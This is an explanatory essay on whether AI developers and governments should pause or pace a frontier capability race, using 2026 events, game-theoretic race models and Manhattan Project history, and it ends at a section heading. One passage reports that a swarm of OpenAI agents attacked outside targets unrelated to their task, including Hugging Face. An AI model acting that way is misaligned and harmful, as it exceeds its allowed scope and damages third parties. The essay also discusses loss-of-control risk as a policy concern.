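# How boards and governments decide whether to stop an AI capability race

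## What does it mean to stop short in a capability race?

A capability race is a contest in which each side speeds up its work because it fears that another will reach a capability first. Companies in the United States and China are now in such a race over artificial intelligence, and both governments take a close interest in who wins. The leading companies are called frontier developers because they train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Stopping short means choosing not to pursue a capability that one could probably reach. A developer that runs out of chips or whose new model disappoints has not stopped short, because it did not choose that outcome. Stopping short requires someone to make the decision and other people to carry it out.

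Stopping and continuing both look dangerous to the people who have to choose. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, from September 2026, explains that a developer that slows down may fall behind, while one that presses ahead may lose control of its systems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that month that no lab had solved alignment (making a system's aims match what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. But two days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause."

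### Why a lead might be decisive

Bessent added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters." That remark reflects the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Most technologies give nobody such a lead. The argument that AI could do so starts from what very capable systems would be able to do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, made a version of it in early 2025 in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, asking listeners to picture a country of ten million people, each a polymath of Nobel Prize standard, living in a data centre. He argued that it would greatly speed up its owner's economy and science, and that it could also analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones.

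That is a great deal of power, but a rival who built the same thing a few months later would have it too. The usual answer is that the head start could grow through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and its newest model lets it do research twice as fast. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has done what used to be a year's work. The follower then gets the same doubling, so it is still six months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled. If each further generation brings another speed-up, the capability gap keeps widening while the follower stays six months behind.

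AI is already helping to improve AI models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR's researchers judged that the company was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they attributed much of the gain to help from AI. The estimate covers one company and one class of task, and the gain is well short of full recursive self-improvement, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, defined as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance.

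The idea that faster research would lead to dominance is still conjecture. It would do so only if research did not run short of chips or time for experiments, rivals could not copy the results, and the leader could turn better models into military or economic advantages before anyone caught up. Any of these conditions could fail. But those who believe dominance is possible will race for it even if they are wrong, and some very powerful people talk as if they believe it. President Trump said in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins," a remark that *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express quoted alongside Bessent's.

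Stopping became a practical question in 2026 for two reasons given in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. By the end of November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed some of their training, and Amodei was asking for legislation to slow the whole field.

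### The racers and the distance between them

Three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lead the race. Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also build frontier models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasted the three American leaders with a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese names that recur are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) picked out the models of these four.

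The lead among American companies changes hands often. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* (2026), gave the scores as 65 for Fable, 60 for Gemini and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), all three companies released new flagship models within ten days.

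In the Associated Press story, Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He was explaining why a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model was a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to make the gaps sound small. Independent measurements are nevertheless close to his. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. A seven-month lag means that the Chinese model matches the score the best American model had reached seven months earlier.

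Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are a separate group of followers, though many of the best are Chinese. They matter for any halt because a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. Epoch AI estimated that they have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

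Other estimates scatter around these, and the disagreement is partly about direction:

- The UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, against six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and described a widening gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warned that the centre probably has a political agenda, and pointed out that the Artificial Analysis index showed the gap holding fairly steady.
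- Stanford's 2026 AI Index had the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April.
- By late November the top American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the top Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought that the lag could grow to nine months.

Much of the variation comes from timing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models. It is also hard to convert a percentage gap on a test precisely into months.

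All of these comparisons date a model by its public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead, since OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The article adds two months to the lead for this, which is its author's personal estimate. One way followers keep up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the Americans' roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about thirteen months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half.

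A six-week stop would use up about a third of a four-month lead, or a fifth of a seven-month lead, if everyone else kept working at full speed. The leader may lose less of its lead over Chinese rivals, because followers who learn from its new models have less to learn from when it slows down.

### What a developer can stop

"Anthropic delays its next AI model" could describe several different events, because a developer can stop one activity and continue the others.

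Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous body of data. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next model to January. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. A developer can keep doing this to a model it already has, so halting only pre-training leaves much room for progress. According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that smaller-scale work would continue during the delay and recover some of the lost progress, though far from all of it.

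Internal use begins once a model is good enough for the developer's own staff to use, which may be months before any customer sees it. This activity matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a model can help build its successor without ever being sold. Anthropic has announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research to make future models more capable.

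Release is the last step and the one the public notices. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports Amodei's account that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Holding a model back keeps outsiders from misusing it, but ChinaTalk's article does not count such delays as slowing AI, because capabilities inside the company keep growing at the same rate.

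Release is also the only one of these activities that outsiders can readily observe. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pre-training or will see when it starts. The New Indian Express makes the same point about data centres, which look the same from the street whether they are training a successor model or answering users' questions.

### Kinds of stop

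A permanent halt ends an activity with no plan to resume it. A pause is a temporary halt to a named activity, such as training, testing, internal use or release. Pacing means slowing capability gains, without halting them, so that safety work keeps up. Amodei distinguished it from a halt to training in his September essay. A capability limit fixes how far a developer may go but not how fast it gets there. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits of this kind, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

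People who favour one of these may reject another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued at length for slowing it down. His three reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop." In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wrote that he had found no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would realise this in time, and wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party.

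The first complaint is about a missing trigger, the event or measurement that should start a halt. The phrase "If we ever came to believe differently" describes a change of mind, which nobody can test for. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities require which safeguards, and a test result can serve as the trigger in those. A halt also needs a condition for ending. Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, and Anthropic itself decides whether that progress is enough.

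### Mandate, authority and effective power

A town hires a lifeguard to keep swimmers safe. That is her mandate, meaning what she has to pursue or protect. If the by-laws let only the harbour master close the beach, she has no authority to close it, even when the waves are dangerous. Suppose the town changes the by-laws and she puts up the red flag, but some swimmers ignore it and others walk to a beach run by another town. She now has the authority but still lacks effective power, which is the ability to make people obey the order and keep obeying it.

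The same three questions apply to any institution that might stop an AI developer: what it must pursue or protect, whether it has the legal right to order a halt, and whether people would obey and for how long. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. For example, an embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In Amodei's September proposal, such evaluators check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. This mandate to watch and report doesn't include the right to halt a training run, so if an evaluator finds something alarming, the company still decides whether to stop. The company can halt its own run but has no say over its rivals' runs.

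## When does a racer gain by stopping?

A company that stops its training while its rivals continue gives up part of its lead. Whether it gains anything in return depends on how much danger the race adds, how much it would mind losing, and what its rivals do next. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work out when stopping is worthwhile.

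### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

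A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, the share of the value that a team loses when a rival wins safely. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the follower accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety level. To win instead, it has to make up the whole lead by dropping precautions, which means running at a safety level just below s − D. That is also its chance of success, so it can expect a payoff of about s − D. The follower is indifferent between the two when

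s − D = s(1 − e), which simplifies to s = D/e.

The leader settles at a care level of D/e, because the follower would gain by overtaking a more careful leader. If D/e is larger than 1, the leader settles at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

If the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5 and the leader starts with complete safety, the follower can cut its own safety to just under 0.8 and win, which raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. The leader would then have to cut its safety to get back in front, and the follower would cut again. The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.4, because the follower's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it undercuts or not. The leader wins, as it would have if both teams had taken every precaution, but the chance of disaster is now 60%. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

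If somebody enforced a minimum safety level of 0.8 on both teams, the follower could no longer go below 0.8, so the leader would stay in front at any level below 0.8 + D, which is 1 here. The paper does not cover this case, but the result follows from its payoffs. The chance of disaster would drop from 60% to almost nothing, even though the rule allows 20%. A leader with a smaller lead of 0.05 could keep a safety level of almost 0.85. Enmity would no longer make any difference, because even a follower desperate to win would have no way to do it. But the rule has to bind the follower, because if only the leader obeyed it, the follower would drop below 0.6 and win.

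The same payoffs also show what a team could gain by leaving the race, another option that the paper does not give its teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the follower expects 0.2 from racing. If it withdrew for good, the leader would have no competitor and could take every precaution, so the follower would get 0.5. Even the leader would do better by withdrawing, since it expects only 0.4 from winning the race and would get 0.5 if its rival took every precaution. If the enmity is 1, the follower gains nothing by withdrawing and the leader loses.

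This works only if the withdrawal is permanent. Once the leader has adopted complete safety, the follower could come back at just under 0.8 and win, and a leader that expects this will not do so. If a third team is close behind, it becomes the new follower.

### What the racers know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which teams know different amounts. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, which they called µ. A high µ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. With µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

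| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Total ignorance is always the safest of the three levels of information. A team that cuts precautions makes its own victory more dangerous, and if it doesn't know where it stands, it can't tell whether the cut will help it win. If it can see a rival just behind it, it knows that the cut could help it stay ahead. Public rankings of frontier developers may therefore add to the pressure to cut precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement would need. When enmity is low and skill matters little, open information can also be safer than private information.

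Adding teams makes the race more dangerous if teams know each other's capabilities, or if they don't even know their own. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and having more teams makes it less likely that a weak one will win.

### A disaster nobody wanted

The teams in that model take their risks knowingly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a danger that can arise without rivalry, when several people who all want what is best for everyone can each take a step that would affect everyone. If each acts on their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group, because only one of them has to underestimate the harm.

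Suppose five developers can each train a model that is in fact too dangerous to build. Each examines the evidence honestly and judges it correctly 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. That 41% would fall to nearer 10% if all five relied on the same flawed test, because they would tend to be wrong together.

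Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compared the problem to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder often pays too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. Deciding together can greatly reduce the risk of a mistake. If the five developers had to follow a majority vote, the group would go wrong only if at least three of them made the same mistake, and the chance of that is under 1%.

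Two blog posts criticize the principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the principle's proposers concede that the historical record does not clearly support it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem because they act less readily. That gives a developer good reason to ask why its competitors have held back, but it doesn't help much if one of the five never asks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for AI.

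### When pausing is the best reply

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Many people would find that odd if the disaster were human extinction. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They modelled two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, or to pause for safety. Victory by a racing state brings a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they based on surveys of AI researchers, while victory by a pausing state brings no such risk.

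Four variables decide what each state should do:

- The capability gap is the distance between the state in front and the one behind.
- The winner's advantage, W, does the work of enmity. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 it makes no difference who wins.
- C is the cost of losing control of the AI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be much larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how often the state that is behind gets there first.

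If two evenly matched states both pause, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), compared with 0.5 for pausing. The two are equal when C is about 1.6. So if its rival is pausing, a state should pause too if it thinks catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good.

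Pausing is much harder to justify when the rival is racing. A state that pauses then has only an 18% chance of winning, and it could still suffer a catastrophe caused by the rival. It should still pause if C is above 8.9, because the added risk of catastrophe from racing would outweigh the better chance of winning. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does.

Both thresholds fall when winning matters less. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 brings them to about 0.8 and 5.9. They also fall when the outcome is less predictable. Doubling σ to 0.2 while keeping W at 1 brings them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

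If one state has a lead of 0.2 and C is 2, with the other values as they were at the start, the leader should pause whatever the other state does, since it will probably win anyway. The state that is behind should race even if the leader pauses, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It suggests that the state that is behind may be harder to stop than the leader.

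These thresholds look low, since almost anyone would say that extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But governments act on the harm they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments began to set up in November 2023. This is good evidence that people are worried, but weak evidence of how a head of government would weigh a 15% risk against losing to a rival. Bessent's "We can't pause" is evidence against their argument, and they accept that competition still dominates.

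The model also makes pausing look easier than it is. A state that pauses can still reach superintelligence without any risk, which assumes that a pause would solve the safety problem completely. The model has only two players, who choose once and cannot opt to continue more carefully. Repeated dealings between rivals could change their incentives. The paper is a preprint that had not gone through peer review.

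### Two ways to describe the race

The argument that stopping is hopeless usually treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, disputes this view and summarizes the argument for it as the claim that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse.

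*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs this view implies, then argues against the view. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI at least as good as the most capable people at every kind of mental work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race is instead a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In both sets of numbers, only the order within each column matters much.

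| What happens | My payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | My payoff in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| I race alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| I hold back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, racing alone beats holding back together, so a promise to stop is worthless unless somebody enforces it. In the second, a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice as long as the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine. The threshold is that low only because Katzke and Futerman made mutual restraint worth ten times as much as a mutual race.

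They based those payoffs on the racers' premises that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. If so, they argued, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. The United States could avoid an attack if the rival didn't realise what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, which would be very hard at that scale. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

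The same premises make losing control more likely and more harmful. Losing control of an AI that could defeat every army would be terrible. The AI would also have to improve very fast to get so far ahead of everybody else's, leaving little time to develop ways to control it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same overwhelming power over their own country, and might end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect from a foreign dictatorship.

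This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that winning would bring safety. It does not prove that a state would stop, and Katzke and Futerman give an example in which it wouldn't. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If it regards these outcomes as equally bad, it will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk. But it would stop if it became convinced that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%.

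According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the two games in one model that accounts for what states believe about the costs and about when AGI will arrive. Root (2026) found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding shared existential risks to such a game could create conditions for cooperation.

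### How much is winning worth?

All this assumes that the winner gets something worth the risk, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. For most of their argument, they grant that AGI would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, and they still conclude that racing is a mistake. They then question whether the winner could dominate everyone else. If it couldn't, losing would be much less frightening, because the losers could resist together and might catch up in time.

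A lead might not turn into dominance. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. They add that spies might steal the winner's technology and wipe out its advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI improved gradually, other states would have time to keep up. The measurements in the previous section, which put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, fit this last possibility so far, but they predate full recursive self-improvement.

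Together, the two arguments weaken the case for racing whether or not the prize is decisive. A decisive prize gives rivals reason to fight over it and makes the technology extremely dangerous, while a lesser one gives racers less reason to take risks. But a country could gain a great deal of wealth and military strength from being first without ever dominating the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI would bring large benefits of this kind, but they don't count the pursuit of them as a race to AGI.

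### The case for holding back, and for racing

The basic case for restraint is that safety work takes time. In an essay, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that developers need to do enough safety work on each generation of AI before they build the next. A developer that runs out of time at any stage may lose control of its AI. Using AI to do the safety research would help, but that takes time too. Carlsmith wants societies to be able to slow down if the evidence calls for it, which he calls "building the brakes".

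In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is going to rush, you have good reason to rush too. If it isn't, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, which can easily outweigh whatever you would gain from winning.

Whether you gain by going slowly depends on how much you dislike the other country's victory. Put the value of a world led by your country at 1 and extinction at 0, and suppose that if both countries go slowly, they have a 90% chance of survival and the result is halfway between your world and theirs. Suppose also that rushing alone gives you a 50% chance of leading the world and otherwise ends in extinction. If their world is worth 0.5 to you, going slowly together is worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, and rushing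 alone is worth 0.5. Rushing against a country that is holding back makes sense only if you value their world below about 0.11, which means you think their victory is nearly as bad as extinction.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake in the AI race. He feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. He also thought a healthy American lead would be good for safety, because the United States could use part of it for extra alignment work and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

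The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this. In it, a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful, and with an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety. But the model takes the lead as given, and in reality trying to widen it may make the rival speed up. Carlsmith makes a similar point about "burning a lead", which means using it for safety work. If everyone is racing to build up a lead, nobody may have much of one to burn. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States pulled ahead, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead for alignment.

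A harder problem is a rival that doesn't believe in the danger. Suppose two evenly matched states face the choice that Roussel and colleagues describe, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. One rates the harm from losing control at 5 and the other at 1. The second will race whatever the first does, because 1 is below the threshold of 1.6. The first would pause if the second did, but it won't pause alone, because 5 is below the 8.9 at which stopping becomes the better reply to a racing rival. Both therefore race, although only one doubts the danger. Carlsmith accepts that a sceptical rival might not want a deal even if somebody offered to enforce it.

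Some people also think that moving faster could be safer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows who is ahead and governments may miscalculate. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already leading to corner-cutting and could end in accidents or war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the argument that alignment research needs advanced systems to study, so slowing AI would also slow safety work. This is a better argument against a complete halt than against pacing, since a developer could keep studying its existing models while it delayed the next one.

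Much therefore depends on whether the rival is racing. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least judging by what it says and does in public. They note that American companies with an interest in light regulation have promoted the idea that it is. They may be right about China's intentions, but a government that fears the worst will want more than the absence of public evidence. It also has to consider that announcing that the other side is bound to race, and acting accordingly, gives the other side a good reason to start.

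### What a mandate can change

An institution's mandate can change how much its directors mind losing the race. Directors who answer only to shareholders have a lot to lose when a competitor takes the market, while those with a duty to see that AI turns out well for everyone have less reason to care who builds it. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.2, the leader's expected payoff from racing was 0.4. If the rival would use the extra time to be careful, the leader should withdraw when its own enmity is below 0.6.

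If the company stays in the race, though, its new mandate won't make it safer. The leader had to run at 0.4 because of the follower's enmity, since the follower was deciding whether to undercut. Rewriting a company's charter doesn't reduce its competitor's desire to win.

A mandate can also change which harms a board counts. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so a catastrophe that ruins everyone may look no worse to them than an ordinary bankruptcy. A duty to the public raises C by making the board count harm to everyone else, though a board convinced of doom might still not stop. A mandate can require outside review before a dangerous step, too. If review cut each of the five developers' error rates from 10% to 2%, the chance that at least one would wrongly go ahead would fall from 41% to about 10%.

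A mandate cannot set the size of a rival's lead, the number of competitors or how much a racer gains by cutting corners. It also cannot impose the minimum safety level that worked so well in the first model, because that requires authority over every racer and the ability to catch cheaters. A national government may have both over the companies on its territory. Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within countries than between them because there is no government above the United States and China to set the rule for both.

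## Why did the nuclear weapon programmes continue when advisers urged a stop?

The people in a government who want to stop a race often lack the authority to order a stop. The models of a race leave this out because they treat each state as a single player that weighs its payoffs and chooses. The American government went ahead with both the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb despite doubts among its own scientists. Some of those building the atomic bomb questioned the work in 1944 and 1945, when Germany was no longer likely to build one first. In October 1949, the government's senior scientific advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, which they expected to be hundreds of times more powerful than the atomic bomb.

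### Germany drops out of the race

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs with British help, began as a race against Germany. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that American scientists had started the work mainly because they knew German scientists were working on the same weapon. The danger was much smaller than they thought. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that a "false fear" of Hitler's plans had spurred Roosevelt's decision to build the bomb.

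Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project with the British team and wanted the bomb only as a deterrent against a German one. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words. Towards the end of 1944 it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, which removed his reason for taking part, and he asked to leave Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

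The laboratory's intelligence chief then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily showed that much of it was invented, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, called him the only physicist to leave the project on ethical grounds.

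Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he asked himself why they stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

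One scientist's resignation made no difference to the project. A mass resignation might have, but scientists could hardly organise one when the first to resign could not explain why he had left.

### Who had a mandate to reconsider?

Groves's job was to deliver a bomb, and Rotblat didn't expect Germany's defeat to make him end the project. The first body with a wider mandate was the Interim Committee, a mostly civilian group under Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. It first met on 9 May 1945, a day after the Allies celebrated victory in Europe.

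The Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes the committee's official function, which was to study wartime controls and publicity and to recommend policies for research and legislation after the war. This mandate did not include deciding whether to finish the bomb or whether to use it. *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, a history by the US Energy Department's scientific information office (OSTI), describes the committee as charged with recommending the proper use of atomic weapons. In practice the committee did consider how to use the bomb, but that is a much narrower question than whether to keep building it.

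The choices had narrowed before the Interim Committee gave its advice. According to the Nuclear Museum, officials were considering six options in spring 1945, ranging from a demonstration in front of observers to an attack on a city without warning. None was to leave the bomb unused. A separate committee under Groves recommended target cities on 10 May. Arthur Compton, a physicist who advised the Interim Committee, recalled that the bomb's use had seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the start. On 1 June, the Interim Committee recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

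Groves later said that the committee existed mainly to show the public that the military had not decided alone, and only secondarily to give advice. He had reason to play down civilian influence, but the committee's actions are consistent with his account.

Stimson's removal of Kyoto from the target list shows how much easier it was to change the plan from above. Groves's committee had ranked the city among its best targets, partly because it was an intellectual centre whose people would appreciate the weapon's significance. Stimson, who had the authority to remove a target, told Groves that he did not want Kyoto bombed, citing its history and culture, and it came off the list. He and Truman could also have had someone examine whether the project should continue once Germany had surrendered, but neither did.

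### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

On 2 June, Compton briefed the staff of the project's Chicago laboratory on the committee's findings. The briefing set off a flurry of activity, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Nine days later, seven scientists led by James Franck submitted a report to the government.

Franck and colleagues argued that the United States could not keep itself safe by maintaining its lead in nuclear weapons. Scientists abroad already knew the basic physics, so secrecy would protect that lead for a few years at most. The Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and would surely find uranium. A larger stockpile wouldn't prevent a surprise attack either, and might provoke one from a rival that feared falling behind. They concluded that only an international agreement with real inspections could protect American cities, and that a surprise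 attack on Japan might destroy the trust needed to reach one. They proposed instead showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

The advisers accurately predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima.

The Franck Report proposed restraint in using and unveiling the bomb, but it did not ask anyone to stop building bombs, so the race to produce more would have continued. If an agreement looked unlikely, its signers wanted the United States to delay even a demonstration and keep developing the technology in secret, because this would lengthen the American lead.

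The government put the question to a panel of four physicists: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. On 16 June 1945, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, they replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. They ended by writing that scientists had no special competence in solving political, social and military problems. The Interim Committee sided with them on 21 June, as OSTI records.

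Leo Szilard, one of the Franck Report's signers, had already tried to see Truman in May, but the president's staff sent him to James Byrnes, who represented Truman on the Interim Committee. In July Szilard gathered about seventy signatures on a petition asking the president not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and still refused them. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* recounts that the appeals went unheeded, and that many scientists organised after the bombings to campaign for international control. During the war they could object only by sending secret documents to the officials they were trying to persuade.

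### Compton's three in a million

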